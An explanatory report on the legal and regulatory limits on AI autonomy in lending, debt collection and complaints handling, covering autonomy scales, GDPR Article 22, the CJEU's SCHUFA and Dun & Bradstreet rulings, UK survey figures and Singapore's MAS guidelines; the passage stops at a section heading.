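# How much autonomy AI may have in lending, debt collection and complaints handling

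## Autonomy, stakes and vulnerability in three kinds of financial decision

Banks and other lenders use automated systems to decide who may borrow, how to pursue people who fall behind on payments, and how to answer customers who complain. Credit scoring, one of the older systems, turns an applicant's financial history into a number that predicts repayment, and a lender can grant or refuse a loan on that score without an employee reading the application. Newer systems, built on large language models, can read a customer's email, look up the account, change a payment date and reply. These newer systems are AI agents, meaning that they choose their own steps and use tools to carry out a task.

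How much an AI system may do before a person has to take part depends partly on the law and partly on each firm's own judgement. The rules differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, and between kinds of decision. Most approaches allow a system less autonomy as the stakes rise and as the customer's circumstances make a mistake harder to bear. They agree much less on what should set the limit.

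### One borrower, ten decisions

Suppose a care worker applies online for a loan of £6,000. Software checks her identity and looks for signs of fraud. A scoring model estimates how likely she is to miss payments, and a rule compares her score with the lender's cut-off. Her score falls in a narrow band just below the cut-off, where the lender has people make the decision, so an underwriter reads her bank statements and approves the loan. Software then sets her interest rate from a table.

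Eight months later she falls ill, loses shifts and misses a payment. A collections system picks the day, channel and wording of the first reminder. She texts back that she is off sick and will pay when she can. The system classifies her reply as a promise to pay and keeps sending reminders. After she misses a second payment, she telephones, and an adviser agrees to three months of lower payments. This is a type of forbearance, the general name for help to a borrower in difficulty, which can also include freezing interest or pausing payments. Meanwhile, software keeps recording the arrears on her credit file.

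She then complains by email that the lender chased her after she had told it she was ill. Software classes the email as a complaint rather than an ordinary query, collects the records and drafts a finding. A complaints handler reads the draft, agrees with it and offers her £150.

Software made seven of these ten decisions and people made three: the underwriter, the adviser and the complaints handler. The count is rough, because the handler started from a finding that software had drafted, and how far the decision was hers depends on how closely she read the file. Managers had also chosen the cut-off, the pricing table and the timetable for reminders, so people had shaped every automatic step, although none of them had looked at this customer. The decision that hurt the customer most was the sorting of her text message, which few lenders would list as a decision.

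### Five levels of autonomy

Graduated scales of automation go back to a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has entered the British debate on finance. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and it names five levels after the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before every step while a weak one may run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

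*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review, adapted the scale to finance. Sheldon Mills led the review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The table sets out the five levels as Mills describes them. The small-business lending example is from Mills, and the others apply the same definitions to loans, arrears and complaints.

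| Level | Person's role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person does the work and calls on the system for help | An underwriter asks for a summary of an applicant's bank statements |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and system plan and act together | A collections adviser and the system build a repayment plan, each revising the other's figures |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and the person gives guidance | The system recommends decisions on small-business loans, and underwriters guide the unusual cases |
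| 4 | Approver | The system prepares or starts an action and the person authorises key steps | The system investigates a complaint and drafts the reply, and a handler signs it off |
| 5 | Observer | The system acts continuously within preset limits and the person monitors results | The system chooses whom to contact about arrears and which plan to offer, and managers read the weekly figures |

The original scale gives the agent more room at levels 3 and 4 than Mills's account sometimes does. In Feng and colleagues' version, a level 3 agent plans and acts over long stretches. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. Mills's table of examples from firms describes level 3 as "AI recommends, human decides". At level 4, the original agent turns to the user only in specified risk scenarios, whereas in Mills's table the system prepares and a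 human authorises. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would need 10,000 signatures under Mills's version and perhaps a few hundred under the original, and could accurately describe either arrangement as level 4. A customer or supervisor therefore learns little from the level unless the lender also says which steps need a signature.

The names are also confusing because other scales apply them to the AI rather than the human. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one in which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises a UK cross-regulatory paper that uses "operator" in nearly the opposite sense from the human operator at level 1, to mean an AI system that handles a bounded workflow from end to end once someone has authorised it.

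Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. A lender can adjust either one. It might let a collections agent run unsupervised but allow it only to send reminders, or let the agent freeze interest and change payment plans but require an employee's consent each time.

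Feng and colleagues built their scale around the user, meaning whoever asks for the agent's services, and this fits lending badly. In their running example, the user wants help with a piece of research, suffers if the agent does poor work, and so has a strong reason to check it. In debt collection, the user is the lender. The borrower who receives the messages has no role on the scale, and at level 4 the person who approves the agent's actions works for the lender. Some of Mills's examples do make the customer the approver, as when an agent moves someone's savings and the saver authorises each step, but the customer has chosen to use those services.

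### Automation is older than autonomy

Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation. When a lender adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automated, the human operator's role stays the same, so the change has little effect on autonomy. If the care worker's lender replaced its scoring model with a far more sophisticated one, the underwriter would still see only the narrow band of cases below the cut-off.

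This correctly describes the lender's staff, but a good deal may change for the applicant. The new model may use different data, refuse different people, and make it harder for the lender to reconstruct how a result was reached when someone asks for a reason. A scale that measures the human role does not capture these changes, and a system can score low for *added* autonomy because the process it replaced already involved no person.

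The three kinds of decision differ in how much was already automated. Automatic credit decisions were routine before language models existed, so the debate in lending is mostly about whether to bring people back in, and for which cases. Complaints handling has depended on a person reading a letter and judging who is right. If software takes over that judgement, the human role shrinks in a way that it did not when lenders upgraded their scorecards. Debt collection falls between the two. Timetables and mass messages have long been automatic, but advisers have tended to handle the conversation about what a borrower can afford.

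Mills notes that suppliers now market older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy as "agentic", which further blurs the distinction. A genuine agent chooses how to approach the task, which tools to use and when to ask for human input. The last of these choices matters most for oversight, because it may determine when a person can make a decision.

### Materiality and reversibility

The stakes of a decision have two parts, materiality and reversibility. Materiality is how much the decision can affect the customer or the firm if it is wrong. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the firm can undo it. A pair of cases shows that the two are separate, although they often go together and are easy to treat as one.

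In the first case, a lender's software misreads a file and adds £5,000 to a borrower's mortgage balance. If the borrower notices the next morning and the lender deletes the entry before it affects a payment or a credit file, the error does almost no lasting harm. In the second case, software texts a routine reminder about £60 of arrears to a phone number that the borrower once shared with a former partner. The lender can apologise and correct its records, but it cannot take back what the former partner has read. A rule that required human review only above a certain amount would guard against the mortgage error but not the text message.

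Errors also become harder to reverse the longer they go unnoticed. A lender can reconsider a refused mortgage application and grant it within a week, but by then the seller may have accepted another buyer. How soon somebody finds an error depends on how the firm has arranged its checks.

Mills expects both considerations to determine what firms hand over to AI. Firms are most likely to fully automate routine, low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and more likely to keep human approval, review or escalation for complex complaints and disputed transactions. This forecast assumes that a firm can tell in advance which group a case belongs to, but a case can look routine at first, as the care worker's text message did.

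### Vulnerable customers

The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not act with appropriate care. The second half of the definition matters because it makes the harm depend on the firm's conduct as well as on the customer's situation. The FCA groups the circumstances under four drivers:

- health, which covers physical and mental conditions that affect a person's ability to carry out everyday tasks;
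- life events, such as bereavement, the loss of a job or the end of a relationship;
- resilience, meaning a person's ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock;
- capability, which covers knowledge of money matters and confidence in handling them, as well as literacy and digital skills.

A person may move in and out of these conditions and may have several at once. The care worker was not obviously vulnerable when she applied. By the time the reminders began, she had a health condition and her income had fallen, but the lender could have learned little from her payment record about why she was behind.

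The stakes of a decision depend on the customer's vulnerability, even when the lender's books look the same. Suppose that software collects a £180 instalment twice and refunds the second payment three days later. A customer with savings may never notice. If the customer has only £40 to last until payday, the rent payment fails and the landlord adds a charge, and the refund reverses neither. Low resilience therefore makes the error only partly reversible. Low capability makes errors last longer, because the customer is less likely to spot the mistake, understand the explanation or press a complaint. Illness or bereavement can have the same effect if the customer stops opening letters. A firm that relies on customers to report its errors will therefore hear least from those who are worst affected.

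### Three forms of oversight

Firms can place a person before, during or after the system's work. Under prior approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. Under review by exception, the system acts alone unless a case meets a set trigger, called the referral threshold, and passes to a person. A lender may base the threshold on the amount at stake, the system's confidence in its answer, or a circumstance such as a mention of illness. Under outcome monitoring, people check results across many cases after the system has acted. Mills also lists a variant in which someone supervises a workflow while it runs, and observes that each choice affects accountability and the customer's route to redress.

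Each of the three forms of oversight has a characteristic weakness, which the care worker's case illustrates. Prior approval would have put her text in front of an employee before the next reminder went out, but every other reply that day would have needed approval as well, and a reviewer with several hundred to clear might have passed hers too. Review by exception takes far less staff time, but it depends on the trigger, and one set to the word "ill" would have missed "off sick". Outcome monitoring could have found a pattern that no reviewer of single cases would see, for instance that borrowers who mention sickness miss more payments than others after the system sorts their replies. The pattern would have shown up only after a number of those borrowers had been through the system.

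The forms of oversight correspond only roughly to the five levels. Prior approval belongs to level 4 as Mills's table describes it, review by exception is close to level 4 in the original scale, and outcome monitoring is what the observer does at level 5. Outcome monitoring can be enough where the firm can put matters right afterwards. Where it cannot, as with the message to the former partner, a later check can protect only future customers.

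### How far firms have gone

In surveys from 2026, more than four in five responding firms were adopting or using AI, but few of those in the UK expected to let AI agents approve outcomes for customers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 respondents in 151 countries, including 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, according to FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases*. Mills cites the report's finding that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level, with 40% at the more advanced stages. Customer support was the leading customer-facing use, at 74%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 52% were already experimenting with AI agents. Mills adds that most of this activity remained limited in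 scope and subject to human oversight.

The Bank of England and the FCA published more detailed UK figures on 26 October 2026. They heard from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey, which included questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 used AI. Among the 105, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Some 46% had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement while they act.

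The figures are lower still for the uses closest to lending, collections and complaints. About 16% of the firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. This evidence suggests that a British borrower in late 2026 was much more likely to get a message from an AI agent than to have one make a decision about them.

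That conclusion applies only to agents. A conventional scorecard that refuses a loan automatically is not an agent, so the 2% doesn't measure how many credit decisions are made without a person. The percentages also count every firm equally, whatever its size. Using the same survey, Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms accounted for 43% of all AI systems. One large bank with an autonomous collections agent could reach more people in arrears than dozens of small firms without one.

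Wraight also reported that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high in materiality, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The drop reflects the spread of AI into less important tasks. In the 2024 survey, a system could count as low in materiality because it applied to a limited number of customers, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. By that standard, a tool that dealt only with recently bereaved borrowers might rate low, however badly it could harm each of them.

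In the 2024 edition, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Both figures still circulate. Firms also described 2% of uses as fully autonomous. This matches the 2% figure from 2026 only by coincidence. The 2026 figure is a share of firms with a certain kind of agent, not a share of AI uses, so the two don't show a trend.

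### Where the limit might come from

There are four competing views on what should limit an AI system's autonomy. One, based in data protection law, is that a customer facing a serious decision has a right to involve a person who can change the result. Supporters of risk tiers would sort uses of AI by the harm they can do and allow less autonomy as the risk rises, whether or not a customer asks for a human. The FCA's approach, which Mills judged sound overall, sets no fixed limit but holds the firm responsible for the outcome, however it was reached. Sceptics of human review doubt that it protects customers much, because people who check a system's recommendations tend to accept them.

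## Position one: a customer has a right to a human decision

A credit score predicts how an applicant will behave from how people with similar characteristics behaved. It can be accurate across a hundred thousand loans and still be wrong about one borrower, who may differ from the group in a way that the data do not record. The borrower often knows about the difference when the lender does not. On this view, anyone who faces a serious decision by a machine is therefore entitled to learn the reasons, to respond to them, and to have a person with the authority to change the decision review it.

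These entitlements depend on one another. An applicant cannot correct a mistake she does not know about, such as the software counting a loan she has already repaid. Even if she points it out, an employee who may only read out the system's answer cannot act on her correction.

Supporters hold that customers have this right whatever the system's error rate. Suppose a scorecard wrongly refuses two applicants in every hundred, and underwriters would wrongly refuse four. A lender that wanted only to minimise mistakes would let the scorecard decide. But the two people it wrongly refuses gain nothing from its lower error rate, and the lender could hear them and still keep the scorecard by having a person step in only when an applicant objects. Courts similarly hear a defendant even when the evidence looks overwhelming, and few people would abolish the hearing if they learned that it seldom changes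 the verdict.

The case for a right to a human decision depends on why being heard matters. If it matters in itself, as a form of respect owed to the person affected, a lender owes customers a hearing even when review almost never changes the outcome. But if a hearing matters only as a way to catch errors, the case for it depends on whether reviewers catch them, which sceptics of human review doubt. EU law grants the hearing without requiring proof that it improves decisions.

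### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

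Suppose the care worker lived in Germany, not Britain, and her score fell well below the band in which underwriters decide. A refusal that no employee had looked at would meet all three conditions. In the original story, an underwriter read her bank statements and could depart from the score, so the decision was not solely automated. An underwriter who confirmed every low score without opening the file would be a harder case, because a person would be present but not meaningfully involved. Meaningful human involvement requires review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result.

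A company may nevertheless take such decisions by machine in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards, and the EU's highest court has since held that they must include the same rights. A customer should therefore be able to obtain human intervention whichever exception the lender uses.

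When a company collects someone's data, separate provisions require it to disclose that it makes automated decisions of this kind and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The person can also ask for that information later, under the right of access in Article 15.

Article 22 allows a lender to refuse loans automatically if it fits one of the exceptions and provides the safeguards. For most borrowers, the "right to a human decision" is therefore a right to have a person decide again after an automatic decision. How freely lenders can automate the first decision depends largely on what "necessary" means in the contract exception. On a strict reading, a lender with a staff of underwriters does not need automation to enter into a loan contract, because it could always ask one of them to decide. On a looser reading, automation is necessary if the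 lender could not offer the product at the same speed or price without it.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy scores from outside agencies, which makes it less obvious who decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law national courts must follow, addressed this question on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay.

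A lender refused a loan to a woman, named OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

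The Wiesbaden court had noticed a gap in legal protection that could leave OQ without an explanation from either company. If the bank alone was treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to her. The bank would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include a creditworthiness score. It found the calculation solely automated because producing such a score was plainly profiling, the GDPR's term for evaluating people by automated processing of their data. It considered the effect serious enough because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. An agency that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision itself if the lender "draws strongly" on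 the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

This matters for firms that rely on an employee at the end of the process to keep them outside Article 22. According to a note on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ. The score still fell under Article 22 because the Court looked at the earlier scoring step, which had largely settled the matter. In effect, the Court gave more weight to the machine's influence on the outcome than to who had signed the refusal.

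Under this test, a bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score is clearly drawing strongly on the score, but the judgment sets no percentage, and the answer is arguable for a bank that refuses six in ten. Lenders therefore have a reason to make the score one factor among several, which could lead to real judgement by underwriters or only to a longer form. The worry about two companies passing a customer back and forth does not arise when a lender calculates its own scores, as the care worker's lender did. The Court's broad idea of a decision might still cover an internal score that underwriters nearly always follow, but it did not have to decide that in this case.

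The CJEU also held in the judgment that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without a customer having to invoke it. A lender must therefore qualify for an exception before it automates any refusals. This rules out a reading of the article under which a lender could automate refusals freely until a customer objected.

The remaining question was whether an exception applied to SCHUFA. A German statute allowed lenders to use scores under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, partly because the statute regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The case went back to that court to decide, according to the law firm Michalsons. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, noted that the scores might well fall within an exception, but that SCHUFA would then have to meet the GDPR's additional requirements for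 automated decisions. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, but it placed duties on the agency, which knows how the score works.

### What a company has to explain

The Court considered the duty to explain again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her how it had reached that result. The agency objected that the information was a trade secret.

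The information CK received was of little use. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good. That seemed inconsistent with the assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information. The agency sent nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the agency had done enough. CK then went to court to have the ruling enforced.

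The Viennese court that heard this second case appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the data about CK that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

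The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand the reasons from either. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used and how, even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

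Such an explanation might tell a refused borrower that she would have passed if her income had been €200 a month higher, or if her file had not shown a missed payment in March. She can check either statement against her own records, and if she did make the March payment, she knows what to contest. This kind of explanation reveals less about the model as a whole. A customer could receive an accurate account of her own refusal without learning that the model treats a whole group of applicants badly, because showing that would take evidence from many cases.

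The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

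### Fines for unexplained refusals

German regulators have enforced these duties against lenders. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*). The company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and did not give them adequate reasons when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. The company accepted the fine.

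In a similar earlier case, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to give a customer understandable reasons why its automated system had rejected their credit card application, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a notice on the authority's annual report for 2023.

Both authorities penalised the failure to explain. Neither announcement describes a penalty for automating the refusals, although the HmbBfDI stressed that the law allows such automation only under narrow conditions. The two CJEU cases also began with people who asked for information and did not get it. Regulators can prove an inadequate answer to a letter more easily than the absence of a valid exception. In the Hamburg case, applicants with good credit histories still received automatic refusals.

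### Proposals to loosen the contract exception

The EU may soon settle the dispute over the word "necessary" in favour of automation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's version would let a company make a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if it could have made the decision by other means, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

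One reasonable argument for the change is that a person could in principle make almost any decision about a loan, so the contract exception would cover hardly anything if that possibility ruled out automation. The change would also give lenders clearer rules. The digital rights network EDRi (2026), which opposes the change, warned that it could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit and employment and reduce human intervention to a formality.

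The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first seemed to side with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. But by June, the draft sent to the governments' representatives, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), included the Commission's central point. Its preamble describes Article 22 as a right with exceptions but adds that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a company from automating it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive. This comparison covers only automated methods, so a lender would not have to consider whether a human underwriter would be less intrusive.

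The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament expected to reach one in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A draft by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier, more protective text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Because no final text has been agreed, the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

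If the change passes, borrowers will keep their right to human intervention after a decision, but they will lose the strict reading of "necessary", the part of the law most likely to require human involvement before a decision is made. Article 22 would rely less on prohibiting automated decisions and more on providing a remedy afterwards, so the right to a human decision would depend much more on how well that remedy works.

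### Small decisions and vulnerable customers

Article 22 applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, with no separate test for whether the customer is vulnerable. This works reasonably well for loan refusals, which are serious for most people, but less well in debt collection, where the harm may come from many small steps.

The care worker's case shows the difficulty. Sorting her text message as a promise to pay had no obvious legal effect. One more reminder would not significantly affect most borrowers, and a lender could reasonably treat the step as minor when designing the system. A month of reminders may be serious for someone ill and short of money, but there is no single message at which it becomes serious.

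Defenders can answer that the article is more flexible than this suggests. It refers to a decision that significantly affects "him or her", which leaves room to consider the person's circumstances, such as a lack of savings. The threshold doesn't seem very high either, since the CJEU dealt with the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract without suggesting that the sum was too small. After SCHUFA, a lender also cannot assume that an early sorting step is only preparation. If software labels a borrower as unwilling to pay, and advisers then nearly always refuse help to people with that label, the label may count as the decision.

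This reply is persuasive when a label leads to a refusal of forbearance or to court action. It is weaker for the care worker's reminders. A court can examine her circumstances afterwards, but the lender has to decide in advance which steps need safeguards, often without knowing who is ill.

Article 22 more directly protects vulnerable customers who are ill. Even where an exception allows solely automated decisions, a company may not base one on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the company must also have suitable safeguards. A lender that wanted software to grant or refuse a payment pause because a borrower was "off sick" would probably have to meet these conditions or let an employee decide.

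However, the rule creates more legal obstacles for a system that uses a borrower's illness to offer help than for one that ignores the illness and continues with the ordinary timetable. The care worker suffered from a system that ignored the illness. The rule also does not cover vulnerability in general. Bereavement, job loss, a lack of savings and difficulty with reading are not health data, although some may appear alongside an illness.

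### Remedies that come late, for those who ask

Human intervention under Article 22 usually comes after the decision, by which time a refused home buyer may already have lost the house. Complaining to an authority or going to court takes even longer. OQ complained to the Hesse authority in October 2018. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, but the ruling did not end her case. In CK's case, which concerned a phone contract that would have cost her €120 a year, over five years passed between the Austrian federal court's finding in her favour and the judgment that defined what she should have been told.

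Few borrowers would go that far, and many will never start. The campaign group noyb has complained that people often don't know that companies use their data for credit scoring, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Those who do must still write to the lender, understand the answer and reply to it, which is hardest for vulnerable customers.

The right of access is one way around this, since it lets a customer learn the reasons before deciding whether to object. EDRi warned that the Commission's omnibus proposal would weaken this right by letting companies refuse or charge for some requests, including those not exclusively related to data protection. That could affect refused borrowers, who usually want the loan and use data protection only as a means to get it. The Council of the EU's June draft emphasised abusive intention, which the company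 would have to demonstrate. That would be safer for an ordinary applicant who asks why the lender turned her down.

Supporters of the right have a good reply to the criticism that it depends on complaints. The prohibition applies in advance and to everyone, including people who have never heard of it. A lender without a valid exception breaks the law with its first automatic refusal, and a regulator can act on that. A single determined claimant can also change how others are treated. OQ's case clarified credit agencies' duties to every consumer they score, and the Hamburg company improved its procedures for future applicants as well as for those who had written in.

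How well this reply meets the objection depends on the exceptions. If the contract exception is narrow, a lender must justify automation before it refuses anyone, so even customers who never ask for a human decision benefit. A wide exception usually lets the lender automate the decision and leaves the customer to object. The omnibus proposal would widen the exception, and so weaken the defenders' best reply to the criticism that the right comes too late and depends on the customer asking.

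The wording of Article 22 gives this position some support. A lender that relies on the contract exception must take "suitable measures" to protect the customer, and human intervention on request is only the minimum. If the lender knows that an applicant has been in hospital or has trouble reading its letters, a regulator could argue that a suitable measure is to send the file to an underwriter without waiting for a request. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* decided that point.

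## Position two: autonomy should fall as risk rises

Article 22 mostly leaves it to the customer to ask for a person to be involved in a decision. Supporters of risk tiers want the lender to involve staff without waiting for a request, and to concentrate on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. They argue that a lender makes far more decisions than its staff can consider properly, so the time advisers spend on routine requests leaves less for more serious cases.

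Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month about customers in arrears. In 200 of them, it decides whether to start repossessing a home. The rest concern small requests, such as moving a payment date or skipping one instalment. A wrongful repossession causes £20,000 of harm, and a wrong answer to a small request causes £300. Staff have time to review 200 decisions a month, and every hundred reviews prevent one mistake. If they choose these at random, they will see about four repossession decisions and 196 small requests, and will prevent roughly £1,400 of harm. If they review all the repossession decisions instead, they will prevent £40,000.

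The figures are only illustrative, but targeting reviews prevents more harm than spreading them thinly whenever harm varies widely between cases and the lender can tell beforehand which cases are serious. Spreading reviews thinly may also make each one worse, because an adviser who has just approved several hundred harmless requests has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Customers also benefit from the lower tier, since a borrower who wants to pay three days late can get an answer on a Sunday night.

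Tiers can also cover steps that Article 22 may miss. A lender could put the sorting of customers' messages in a high tier even though no single message has a legal effect. Whether it would think to do so depends on how it draws the tiers. They can apply to a type of system, one firm's use of it, a single action or one customer's case. Finer tiers match the stakes more closely, but the lender needs to know more in advance to set them.

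### How Singapore rates the risk of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *From principles to practice*, described MAS's recommendations on AI as non-binding, but thought MAS was increasingly likely to use routine inspections to examine how firms govern AI.

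MAS had published a draft in November 2025, which set out how a bank should rate its AI. The bank first finds out where it uses AI and lists each use in an inventory. It then assesses what MAS calls the "risk materiality" of each use on three dimensions, which Hogan Lovells summarise as follows:

- impact, meaning the consequences for the firm, its customers and others if the AI fails;
- complexity, which depends on the technology, what the firm applies it to and the data it uses;
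- reliance, which takes in how much autonomy the firm gives the AI and how far people oversee the process it supports.

Risk materiality is therefore broader than materiality alone, which comes under the impact dimension. The other two dimensions can then raise or lower the rating.

Two systems at the care worker's lender show how this might work. The scoring model would rate high on impact, because it can deny someone a loan, and high on reliance, because no underwriter looks at applications outside the narrow band below the cut-off. If it is a conventional scorecard, it would rate low on complexity. The software that sorted her text message would probably rate higher on complexity, because it has to interpret ordinary language, and just as high on reliance, because nobody read the messages. Its impact is harder to judge. A sorting error can mean that a sick borrower receives reminders for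 a month, but an assessor who thought of the tool as a filing aid would consider only the misfiled message and rate the impact too low.

A bank can lower its rating for reliance by adding an employee who approves each result. The system deserves the lower rating if the employee studies the files, but an employee who approves 300 an hour without opening them leaves the risk unchanged. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* explains that the draft distinguished inherent risk, before a firm applies its controls, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. That distinction could help a supervisor see how much of a low rating depends on the employee's review, provided the bank leaves that review out of its estimate of inherent risk.

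### What follows from a high rating

The draft expected more from the bank as the rating rose, but did not set a maximum level of autonomy for each rating. A highly autonomous system in a sensitive area would therefore have to pass more tests and operate under closer supervision. Credit decisions were among the uses that needed stricter oversight and testing, according to *Singapore*, a briefing on the consultation by the law firm Bird & Bird. Another law firm's briefing, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, adds that the draft called for contingency plans for high-risk AI, and that how fully a bank should be able to explain a system depended on how much it relied on the system and how the system affected customers. MAS also proposed that banks with material overall exposure to AI risk set up a dedicated committee drawn from several departments.

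The draft asked banks to give the people who monitor AI the necessary capabilities and authority, to design systems that people can oversee, and to review these arrangements regularly. Lexplosion Solutions reports that banks also had to allow for decision fatigue and for automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept what a system recommends. These expectations resemble the conditions for meaningful human involvement under European data protection law, but they concern whether a bank's oversight works across all its cases. A refused borrower could not use them to demand that an underwriter look at her case. The bank could arrange its oversight as prior approval, review by exception or outcome monitoring.

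Much of the practical detail is in a toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed it under Project MindForge, which MAS had started in response to generative AI. Its main part is a handbook that covers conventional AI, generative AI and agents, with specific practices for each of its 17 recommendations. Firms can adapt the toolkit to their business and risk appetite. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that the toolkit includes case studies from participating institutions, and that the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on safeguards for generative AI four days later.

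A rating can also go out of date. A reader's letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), argued that banks should check whether their escalation points still match the risks as agents take on new tasks. A lender might start with an agent that only sends reminders, and set it to call an adviser when a customer mentions a court. If the lender later lets the agent offer repayment plans, a customer can agree to a plan that leaves too little for food without mentioning a court, and the agent will not call an adviser.

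### The industry's objections to the draft

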